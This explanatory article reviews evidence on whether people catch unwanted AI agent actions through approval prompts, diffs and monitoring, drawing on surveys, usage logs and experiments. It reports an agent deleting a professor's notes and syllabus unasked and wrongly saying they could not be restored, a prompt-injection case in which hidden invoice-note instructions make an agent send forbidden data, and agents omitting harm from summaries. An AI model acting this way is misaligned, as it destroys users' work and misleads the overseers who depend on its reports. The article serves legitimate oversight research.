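In the November case, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes. When he came back from lunch, a year of constitutional law notes and his current syllabus were gone, as Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reported on 6 November 2026.

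PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) reproduces Baude's post on X about the loss, along with part of the agent's message to him. The agent admitted that it had accidentally deleted the syllabus and the notes, and said they couldn't be restored. It also said that it had found a wrong citation while checking the pages and that it hadn't edited the notes.

The published accounts don't mention a prompt here either, and nothing in them suggests that Baude saw the planned deletion before it happened. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, says that nobody has disclosed which model Baude used or how it had access to his files. A forced confirmation would have delayed the deletion until he returned, but the files disappeared while he was at lunch, so the agent was most likely working under an earlier approval or in a mode that didn't require confirmation for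 deletions.

The agent was wrong about recovery. Baude got the files back through Dropbox, which had kept earlier versions. Cross points out that the agent couldn't access this history. In the September case, by contrast, the local Git history was inside the project the script was deleting.

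## Do developers read confirmation prompts?

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of confirmation prompts. It used the figure to suggest that manual approval protects users less than it seems to, because people stop paying close attention after clicking "approve" often enough, a problem it called approval fatigue. But it didn't explain how it had counted the prompts, what period the figure covers, or whether users treat file edits differently from shell commands. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave a higher figure, 97%.

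The approval rate doesn't prove that hardly anyone reads the prompts, because people who read every word would also approve most of them if the agent mostly proposed sensible things.

### What the approval rate leaves open

If users refuse 70 of 1,000 prompts, the approval rate is 93%. All four of these invented cases fit it:

| Unwanted actions among the 1,000 | Unwanted actions refused | Wanted actions refused | Share of unwanted actions stopped |
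|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 0 | 100% |
| 140 | 70 | 0 | 50% |
| 140 | 35 | 35 | 25% |
| 10 | 0 | 70 | 0% |

Users who stop every unwanted action can have the same approval rate as users who stop none, because people also refuse wanted actions. They may prefer to run a command themselves, or they may think of a better idea when they read the prompt.

In general:

approval rate = 1 − [b × r + (1 − b) × f]

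Here b is the share of prompts that show an unwanted action, r is the share of those that the user refuses, and f is the share of all other prompts that the user refuses. r is what matters for safety. Anthropic's figure gives only the left-hand side of the equation, so we can't calculate r without also knowing b and f.

With 93% approval, users can have stopped unwanted actions at no more than 7 prompts in 100. If agents propose unwanted actions more often than that, users must be approving some of them. Anthropic doesn't give an estimate of b, the rate of unwanted proposals, with either of its figures.

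The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Refusals fell from 70 to 30 per 1,000 prompts, perhaps because users grew tired or because a better model proposed fewer bad actions. The mix of people answering prompts may also have changed, since auto mode arrived in between and took some users away from manual approval. Anthropic gives no method for either figure, so it may also have counted differently.

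Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which is a more useful clue because it shows that they don't approve everything. But a plan sets out a whole approach, so it gives a careful reader much more to object to than a prompt to run the tests does, and rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks a 97% approval rate suggests that many users click through by reflex. That seems likely, though the company was also arguing for replacing those prompts with its own automated reviewer. Measuring r directly requires an experiment that plants a known bad action in a prompt.

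### What developers say they do

Another approach is to ask people. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115. The survey ended early for eight respondents who hadn't noticed agents asking for permission, so 107 answered the questions about permissions. They could choose several descriptions of how they handle requests, so the shares below overlap.

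| Answer | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
| Reads requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skims requests | 33.6% |
| Checks the named file | 31.8% |
| Focuses on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approves by default | 20.6% |
| Looks harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges | 76.6% |
| Looks harder at unexpected requests | 63.6% |
| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |

Of the survey's 107 respondents, 51 (fewer than half) said they read requests carefully, while 75 (70.1%) said they pay close attention to permissions. At least 24 people therefore said they pay close attention without claiming to read carefully. Some of them may have been thinking of their settings, or of checking only the risky requests. It is also easier to agree that you pay attention than to say that you read every prompt. Either way, results can differ by more than 20 percentage points depending on how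 the question is worded.

The 76.6% figure is the most encouraging because a safeguard against unwanted changes can work even if people examine only the prompts that matter. Developers can approve file reads without examining them, as long as they stop to check deletions. One interviewee described doing roughly this, paying "much closer attention" when the agent tries to write, especially if the request is unexpected. 69.2% of respondents also said they were less likely to allow deletions than other actions, and 23.4% said they would never allow them.

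Checking the file named in a prompt only helps if the prompt shows the danger. Someone who does so would notice that the web shop's agent was about to edit `test_pricing.py`, and might then ask why a test needs changing. But this check wouldn't have caught the deletions caused by `make package`, because that command names no file. One interviewee had approved an action, and the agent then did something they didn't expect.

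The interviews also suggest why people read less. One participant did read the requests and found it exhausting. Another complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of being faster. A third worried about permissions at first, but kept seeing similar requests and "stopped caring", which is consistent with research on habituation. Deadlines also make people read less. A developer with three hours to deliver something described having the agent generate it, testing whether it worked and shipping it without reading anything.

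Developers sometimes have good reason to be less careful, though. Three interviewees pay less attention when the agent works in a controlled environment such as a sandbox, where a bad action can do less damage. A developer who is less careful for that reason may be no worse protected than before. The 33.6% who reported becoming less careful could include such developers as well as those who click yes out of boredom, and the survey figure doesn't separate the two groups.

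### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Developers might skim prompts but catch problems later, when they review the code. Wu and colleagues asked the same people about both habits. They recruited current users of coding agents over five weeks in August and September 2026. Some came through social media posts and referrals, mostly on LinkedIn, and others through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies.

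The researchers kept 203 of 583 submissions. They removed 122 that failed basic checks for duplicates, missing answers and inattention. They then dropped 251 responses from the social media group for taking less than 13 minutes, when pilot participants had taken a median of 24. Finally, they reviewed 38 suspicious responses by hand and removed seven, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". Of the 203 remaining developers, 124 came from social media and referrals and 79 from Prolific.

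Respondents to the survey reported how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. The share who answered "often" or "very often" ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for going online or using connected tools. Overall, 64% often approved at least one type without close review.

The share was 61% among the 105 developers who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, and 67% among the other 97. Many careful code reviewers therefore aren't careful with every kind of action. They may still be somewhat more careful with actions than the other developers, but the survey is too small to tell. The odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.42), so the data are consistent with odds anywhere from 59% lower to 42% higher among careful code reviewers.

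The 61% includes developers who read every proposed edit but let the agent look things up online without checking, so it is not the share of careful reviewers who approve file edits blindly. Of the action types that Wu and colleagues single out in their results, modifying the configuration for deployment, infrastructure, databases or production systems is the one that plainly involves changing files or settings. Running a destructive or privileged command may also change or delete files. Reading secrets, accessing personal or proprietary data, and going online don't in themselves change a file.

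Developers who inspect diffs were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including both types that can change files. The rank-biserial correlations ranged from −0.25 to −0.33. Suppose every developer who inspects diffs were paired with every developer who doesn't, with no ties. A correlation of −0.3 means that the one who inspects diffs would approve actions without close review less often in 65% of the pairs.

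Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check before they approve, which fits the complaint that many prompts show only a raw command. But developers in the survey chose whether to inspect diffs, and those who did may have been more cautious to begin with. The survey therefore can't establish that showing someone a diff would make them read more closely.

### More freedom and more awareness, but no more care

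The survey suggests that developers who give their agents more autonomy also tend to check the remaining requests less closely. Respondents rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning, and Wu and colleagues compared each rating with how often respondents approved each of the seven action types without close review. In 48 of the 77 comparisons, more autonomy went with more frequent approval without close review. The correlations were weak to moderate, between 0.16 and 0.43 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. More autonomy didn't go with more use of other safeguards in any of 110 comparisons.

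Developers who knew about the risks tended to review agents' actions less closely. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported knowing of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents and where they had been recruited. For six of the seven action types, developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving actions without close review more often.

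The survey doesn't show that reading about incidents makes people careless. It took place at one point in time, so the careless approvals may have come first and led to the incidents people remember. People who tick many boxes in one question may also tick many in another, although this habit wouldn't explain several of the survey's results. The safer conclusion is that warning developers about agents is unlikely to be enough to make them read the prompts.

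### How much weight the surveys can bear

Both surveys rely on what developers say about themselves. Few developers like to admit that they approve things unread, so they are probably less careful than they report. A third of the respondents to Salerno and colleagues' survey said they had grown less careful, which the researchers call a likely underestimate. Records of behaviour point in a similar direction. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that 400 repeat reviewers of agents' code approved more and commented less as they gained experience, though they were judging submitted code, not prompts.

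The responses may also overstate how common it is to approve requests without close review. Wu and colleagues didn't ask about lists of pre-approved actions, so some respondents may have counted actions that a standing rule had let through. Approving a familiar, low-risk request without close review can also be sensible, so the researchers treat it as a habit rather than a mistake.

Neither sample represents developers in general. Salerno and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through their industry contacts, Reddit and other social networks, and they warn that people with strong experiences or opinions may be overrepresented. Wu and colleagues offered US$6, and 64% of the respondents who named their country lived in the United States. Their time limit may also have affected the results. It presumably removed many people who only wanted the money, but people who rush through a survey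 might also rush through prompts, so removing them could make developers look more careful than they are. The main estimates were in the same direction among the Prolific respondents, none of whom the time limit excluded.

Both studies also cover only people who work in software, which excludes users like William Baude, who lost his lecture notes. Someone who doesn't program may find a shell command in a prompt close to unreadable.

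Surveys also measure the share of developers who read prompts, while the chance of stopping an unwanted change depends on the share of prompts that get read. Imagine 100 developers, of whom 48 read every prompt and get 10 a day, while the other 52 read none and get 100 a day. Only 480 of the 5,680 daily prompts, or about 8%, would be read. Real differences are surely less extreme, and they could also run the other way, since people who switch most prompts off see few of them. So the 47.7% isn't the probability that a user examines a given prompt. For an unwanted change, that probability could be higher if the prompt looks dangerous, or much lower if it looks routine.

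### From approving to interrupting

Usage logs don't rely on developers' own accounts of what they do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined data on Claude Code users who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

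Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, answering fewer prompts doesn't mean giving up control. Anthropic therefore argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

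This has some merit. A person who interrupts has usually noticed something, and the web shop's developer could press Escape if they saw the agent turn to a settings file. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed, and 35% said they had intervened because the agent was about to modify files it shouldn't touch. But the usage figures are averages, and they don't show that the people who auto-approve are the ones who interrupt. Suppose 40% of experienced users' turns run with auto-approval and are never interrupted, while users interrupt 15% of the other turns. The average is still 9% (0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09), even if nobody monitors the auto-approved work. That extreme is unlikely, but the published averages don't rule it out.

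Anthropic mentions other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The program also asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people finding a setting they already wanted. And anyone who reaches 750 sessions has chosen to keep using the product, while people who had a bad experience with it may have stopped earlier.

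Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Some of the corrections must have stopped unwanted file changes, but the categories don't show how many.

Above all, the logs don't record the bad changes that nobody interrupted. The agent ran without interruption in about 91% of experienced users' turns, but the logs don't show whether the user was watching and approved or was away. Monitoring also takes effort, because the user has to keep up with the agent's choices at the agent's speed. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each instruction set off about 10 actions on average, and users made only about 20% of the decisions about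 how to carry out the work, such as which files to change.

Many users have also cut the number of prompts without turning them all off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands. Many of these rules allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which executes whatever code it is given, so Anthropic considers them almost the same as allowing every command. 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 97% approval rate doesn't cover the actions these users approved in advance.

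*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent collection of sessions that open-source developers agreed to publish, gives less support to the idea that developers increasingly monitor agents as they work. Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and the rate stayed stable over the months of the study. This doesn't directly contradict Anthropic, because the rate for the whole group can stay stable even if individual users interrupt more as they gain experience. The volunteers may also be unusual, since they were early adopters who didn't mind having their sessions read.

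Developers still sent the agent a correction, a rejection or a failure report after about 46% of prompts, and did so about as often when the agent had written virtually all the code. These objections came after the agent had finished its turn, so they help with an unwanted file change only if the old version can still be recovered.

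## When a prompt shows an unwanted action, how often do people refuse it?

In an August experiment, participants who had to answer a prompt for every action refused 142 of the 238 overreach actions they saw (60%) and approved the other 96. The experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), used planted bad actions and included 113 people from outside the software industry. Surveys and usage logs can't measure this refusal rate.

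### A simulated day with an assistant

Each participant supervised an AI assistant through a scripted day of sorting email, catching a flight and finishing trip plans. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with the trip budget. Participants weren't told which were which. Every action came with a one-line description in plain language, so participants didn't have to interpret shell commands.

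Yan compared three ways of deciding what the assistant could do:

- **A prompt for every action.** 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Prompts selected by a model.** A language model had judged each action in advance. It let eight run and left ten for the 44 participants to decide, including all seven overreach actions.
- **Rules written by the user.** Before the day began, 35 people set a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The choices were to do it automatically, ask first, or never do it. Five routine actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

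Two measures capture the outcome:

overreach-blocking rate = overreach actions blocked / all overreach actions

required-completion rate = required actions carried out / all required actions

Both are necessary, because someone who refuses everything gets a perfect score on the first and zero on the second.

### What people approved

The blocking rate was 60% with a prompt for every action, 54% with prompts selected by a model, and 40% with written rules. The table shows how many people approved each overreach action when a prompt for it appeared.

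| Overreach action | Prompt for every action | Prompts selected by a model | Rules written by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88%) | 37 of 44 (84%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 (35%) | 16 of 44 (36%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
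| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 (21%) | 13 of 44 (30%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 44 (43%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| All seven | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |

The timesheet deletion matters most here because it is the only one of the seven unwanted actions that destroys a file. Two of the day's required actions were also deletions, of a promotional email and a duplicate itinerary, but nobody had asked the assistant to touch the timesheet. About a third of the people in the first two groups allowed the deletion, although the prompt made clear that it was permanent. The first group had only 34 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 52%.

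Participants who answered every prompt allowed 94.1% of the required actions and 40% of the overreach, so they weren't simply clicking yes. They spent an average of 142.1 seconds on 18 prompts, or 7.9 seconds each, which is enough time to read one short line. The model-selected group averaged 12.0 seconds per prompt (120.0 seconds for 10 prompts), perhaps because the model had already handled most of the easy cases. That group still approved 46% of the overreach, so removing eight routine prompts didn't make people noticeably stricter about the rest. Some clicks may have been very fast, but a lack of reading time is unlikely to explain most of the approvals.

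### Why written rules blocked less

Most of the rules that participants wrote left the decision to a later prompt, so participants did not get the benefit of deciding calmly in advance. They chose "ask me first" in 114 of the 140 rules and "never" in only 16. For deletions, 29 of the 35 participants chose to be asked.

The rules therefore left participants to decide on 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions, and they approved 133 of them. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked 31. The rules fell short because participants approved so many of the prompts. If they had refused as often as people in the every-action group did, rules and refusals together would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than prompts alone.

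Both actions involving private information were overreach, and none of the simulated day's tasks needed one, so choosing "never" would have blocked nothing useful. Yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask", which is understandable, since they didn't know what the assistant would propose. In a questionnaire before the simulated day, participants had said whether an assistant should ever do various things on its own. The rules later produced prompts for 56 overreach actions of kinds they had answered "never" to, and participants approved 24 of them.

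Yan preregistered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the main data. After adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the every-action group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). That difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the 14.5-point difference from the model-selected group did not. The rules also did not clearly save time. They cut the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9, at about 9.0 seconds each, but writing the rules took about 31 seconds.

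The rules group approved more of the actions it was prompted about, 67% against 40%, but this isn't a fair causal comparison. Members who chose "never" for deletions didn't see the timesheet prompt, and they were probably the most likely to refuse it. This can't account for the whole difference, because even if everyone who saw no prompt would have refused, the group would have approved 133 of 245 actions, or 54%. But 19 of its 35 members joined after Yan had stopped assigning people to groups at random, and the groups also differed in when and how they made decisions. The gap in blocking was similar among participants assigned at random, but that doesn't explain why the rules group approved more at the prompts. Perhaps choosing "ask me first" made people feel they had already been careful, though the experiment didn't test this.

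### What the 60% measures

Overreach isn't always unwanted. Someone who reads "Add $12 travel insurance" and agrees may want insurance, and hardly anyone objected to the call to the airport. With that call excluded, people in the every-action group approved 32% of the overreach instead of 40%. Some of the remaining approvals were presumably sensible decisions to accept an offer, so 40% is too high an estimate of how often people make a mistake.

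People can also overlook what is wrong with an offer because it looks helpful. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024), participants drafted a message and then compared it with an agent's version that revealed more sensitive information, and 48.0% preferred the agent's version or thought both were equally good.

Participants in Yan's simulation stood to lose no real timesheets or money, and the instructions told them that there were no right or wrong answers. People might refuse more often if the files were their own, or less often after a month of prompts, when they are trying to finish something else. The session took about 11 minutes, and seven of the 18 actions were overreach, so participants had far more reason to stay alert than they would during a day of routine commands.

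Anthropic's published approval rates suggest that Claude Code users refuse less often than Yan's participants did. If Claude Code users had refused 60% of unwanted actions and 5.9% of wanted ones, as Yan's every-action group did, the earlier approval rate of 93% would mean that about 2% of prompts showed an unwanted action. But the later rate of 97% would be impossible, because users would refuse at least 5.9% of prompts even if every action were wanted. Claude Code users must therefore refuse wanted actions, unwanted actions or both less often. They may only be refusing fewer wanted actions, which would be harmless, so the approval rates don't establish that they miss more unwanted ones.

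One deletion in a simulation is also weak evidence about how often people refuse unwanted file changes. The prompt described that deletion far more clearly than a prompt for `make package` describes the deletion of `.env`.

### When the prompt contains more of the evidence

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the content of a prompt matters. In its main example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. But a supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by filling `report.csv` with individual invoice rows. It then asks for permission to send the auditor that file. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

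The researchers gave each of 80 unpaid volunteers one of four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
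| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

The most informative prompt included a sentence explaining that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The prompt didn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still had to check it against the instruction.

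Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The first two prompts left out the user's restriction, so the 55% figure reflects missing information more than carelessness. Stating the consequence may have helped further. The adjusted rate of bad approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, both prompts had seven bad approvals out of 30. The researchers didn't preregister their analysis, and each prompt had only 20 reviewers.

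People also refused more good requests as the prompts became more informative. This drawback would be larger if bad requests were rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are bad and the rates in the table still apply. With the most informative prompt instead of the short description, people would refuse about three more bad requests and about 58 more good ones. They would also spend twice as long on each decision, which would be a heavy burden for a developer who gets hundreds of prompts in a session.

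Better presentation can also make people more confident in an agent's work when they miss its errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people used a redesigned record of an agent's work. They found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

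### Overseeing an agent on manipulative websites

People can also stop an agent while watching it work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied this on websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example with a box already ticked to share personal data. They built 16 sites, each with a different trick, and recruited 22 participants. Each person did eight tasks alone. For the other eight, they watched a recorded video of OpenAI's web agent, Operator, to simulate overseeing it. Letting the video play counted as approval, and skipping the task as disagreement.

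The share of people who avoided the trick was higher with oversight for 10 of the 16 designs, lower for two, and 100% with or without it for the other four. Averaged across the designs, oversight raised the share from 72% to 85%. For the pre-ticked box, it rose from 33.3% to 80.0%. For a page that made registration look compulsory when it wasn't, it fell from 40.0% to 25.0%. Only about 11 people faced each design in each condition, so two or three people acting differently could change the percentage for any one design considerably.

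Much of this avoidance was due to the agent. When Tang and colleagues had earlier tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five had the lowest avoidance rates when people oversaw the agent, ranging from 25.0% to 81.8% and averaging 54%. The tricks therefore succeeded almost half the time when the decision depended most on the person. When people worked alone, they avoided the same five less often, 33% of the time on average.

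Participants avoided more tricks when overseeing the agent than when working alone, but they noticed fewer. They reported no awareness of a manipulative design in 66% of cases when overseeing the agent, compared with 59% when working alone. Many stopped a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms, without identifying the trick. Participants also tended to look only at what the agent had selected, and one said of the other options, "I did not even see other ones." A safeguard can work without the user understanding the danger, but only if the agent's behaviour looks odd, and a plausible edit to a test file may not look odd.

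### Developers and harmful edits

There appears to be no published experiment in which developers face prompts for harmful or out-of-scope file edits and the researchers count the refusals.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) comes fairly close to measuring this. Its 16 participants used agents on tasks involving files, the terminal and messages, and in some tasks the agent went beyond what they had previously allowed. The paper reports what kinds of permission people granted, but not how many of the excessive requests they refused. Before the study, 13 of the 16 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. With ordinary prompts during the study, participants chose it in only 13.3% of decisions. People may be more careful when they know researchers are recording them, although each "Always Allow" also removes later prompts from the count.

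Another experiment, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), included programming tasks but measured whether people noticed an attack, not whether they refused an action. The 303 participants worked with agents that an attacker had compromised. The researchers then asked them whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing. With a single warning at the start, 8.6% noticed, compared with 25.0% when a dialog interrupted them at the suspicious output and made them acknowledge it. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the exact difference is uncertain.

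In one of the programming tasks, the agent recommended a malicious software package. None of the participants with advanced technical expertise noticed, compared with 8.1% of the others. In a task about judging code quality, 9.1% of the experts and 13.5% of the others noticed the attack. These differences are too small to show that expertise makes people worse at spotting an attack, but they give little reason to expect developers to refuse many more bad edits than Yan's participants did.

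## Does showing edits in the foreground help people notice bad ones?

A visible edit gives the user more to judge than a one-line prompt does, but the user may not look at it. Developers who inspect diffs say they less often approve actions without close review, but this may be because they are more careful people. Whether showing edits helps depends on what appears on the screen, whether anyone is watching, and how often people recognise a bad edit when they see it.

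### What each kind of display shows

VS Code offers most of the common ways to show edits. In the editor window, the user can open a file from a list of changed files and step through the highlighted edits, which are already saved to disk. A multi-file diff shows all the changed passages in one view. In the separate Agents window, the user can mark each file as reviewed, and Microsoft notes that the mark disappears if the file changes again. Many harnesses also show a live trace, a running log of the agent's messages and tool calls.

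| Display | What the user can see | What the user can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Changed file open in the editor | The new text in its surroundings | Changes to any file that isn't open |
| Coloured diff | The exact lines added and removed | Unchanged code that depends on those lines |
| List of changed files | A file that has nothing to do with the request | What changed inside each file |
| Live trace | Edits and commands in the order they happen | What a command does to files |

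A list of changed files is probably the quickest way to notice that an agent has gone beyond the request, because the user only has to spot a name that doesn't belong. But the list can be incomplete. VS Code's list of edits awaiting review omits changes made by shell commands and scripts, because it covers only supported editing tools. Microsoft advises users to check the project's changes in Git as well. After the `make package` command, Git would show that `test_pricing.py` was missing, but not that `.env` was.

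A diff also can't show an edit the agent should have made but didn't. The web shop's total is still €179.99 because the agent never fixed the rounding, and the diff doesn't highlight the missing fix.

### When nobody is watching

Showing edits live does little for someone who doesn't watch them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, who rarely followed an agent's work as it happened and mostly skimmed the trace when they did look at it. They tended to give agents small tasks that finished quickly, so waiting for the result was reasonable, but it would be less so for a job that runs for hours.

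Few people could read everything an agent writes. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens a second, where a token is roughly three-quarters of an English word. An average adult reads about five tokens a second, so reading the full output would take six to nine times as long as the agent takes to write it.

When an agent works in the background, the user may have no open file to watch. They see the edits later in a finished diff or a pull request (a set of changes that someone can review before it is merged into the main project). By then it is too late to interrupt the agent, and there is more to read. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes diffs that keep growing as agents change many files in a single session.

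Running several agents at once makes bad edits harder to notice. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people at their own research organisation who regularly did so, most often with three sessions. Ten arranged their screens so that they could see every session at once. Five of the ten split the main screen between sessions, which made the windows so small that they could easily miss details. Developers often missed an agent's update after looking away even briefly. One got absorbed in one window and then couldn't remember what they had told Copilot to do in another. Someone who has forgotten the request would struggle to notice that an edit goes beyond it.

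The researchers then built a dashboard that shows what each agent is doing, which files it has touched and whether it needs an answer. In a test with 16 developers, the dashboard raised the rate at which they completed short coding tasks by 63%. The developers didn't report significantly more control, or more success in redirecting the agents. A status display can show developers which agent to look at, but they still have to read the edits to judge them.

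The main agent can start subagents to do parts of a job, and their edits can be harder to see. If the harness shows only a subagent's closing summary in the main conversation, the user has to open a diff to see what it did. The summary is a poor substitute for the diff because agents often don't mention the harm they have done.

### Faulty code in plain view

In *Looks Fine to Me*, published in October 2026, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to do with an AI agent. The agent wrote its edits straight into the file open on the screen, so participants could hardly miss them. Participants could read and change the agent's code, run it with their own inputs and ask the agent questions. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it in, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

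In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a silent defect, meaning it broke one of the requirements but still passed the checks. In the last two, the code failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem.

One silent defect was in a task about adding up members' charges, where the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

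Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. (One further task had no usable outcome.) The researchers traced how far people got:

| What participants did | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 of 71 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 resolved in other ways |

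Nearly everyone did some checking, but much of it couldn't have exposed the fault. In 23 tasks, people did only generic checks, such as asking the agent to review its own code. In five others, they saw the evidence but misread it.

Participants were also often confident in code that was still defective, rating their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks with an unresolved defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Slower checking may well have helped, but the longer time also includes repairing the code, so the difference doesn't show how much people would gain by slowing down.

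Participants with more Python skill resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no clear relationship with success. Success also varied by defect, from 8% for the hardest to 75% for the refund error, so a different set of defects could have produced a very different average.

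Results improved from 10 of 36 in the first round to 18 of 35 in the second. Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done, so many learned that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. Participants were no more likely to do extra checking in the second round, but more of them recognised what was wrong. Every participant saw the feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

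A visible failure may also make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people and the tasks differed, so this is only weak evidence. Across all task orders, people caught about as many silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

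The experiment doesn't establish whether foreground display helps, because every participant had it. It is also only indirect evidence about unwanted file changes. Participants had asked for the function that the agent wrote, and they had to work out whether its logic met the requirements. An extra file or a deletion can be much easier to notice, because the user only has to know what they asked for. A developer who would miss the refund error might see at once that a pricing fix shouldn't change a settings file. But participants also had advantages that ordinary users lack, including a single function to examine and a written list of requirements to compare it with.

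### Noticing changes outside the request

The closest evidence on unrequested changes is a small field study. Sahni, Zhang and colleagues (*Rasoi*, 2026) built a tool that draws a map of a program's parts and marks which ones an agent has added, modified or removed. Twelve developers used it for a week on their own projects.

One developer had asked an agent to make an Android accessibility app "more robust". A "-1" on the map alerted the developer that the agent had removed something, which turned out to be a sound that warned users. Another developer spotted a highlighted module and said it "shouldn't have ever been changged". A third had asked for a program to be split into modules and became suspicious when the map showed no new parts, before running the code and finding it broken. The missing work would have been harder to see in an ordinary diff.

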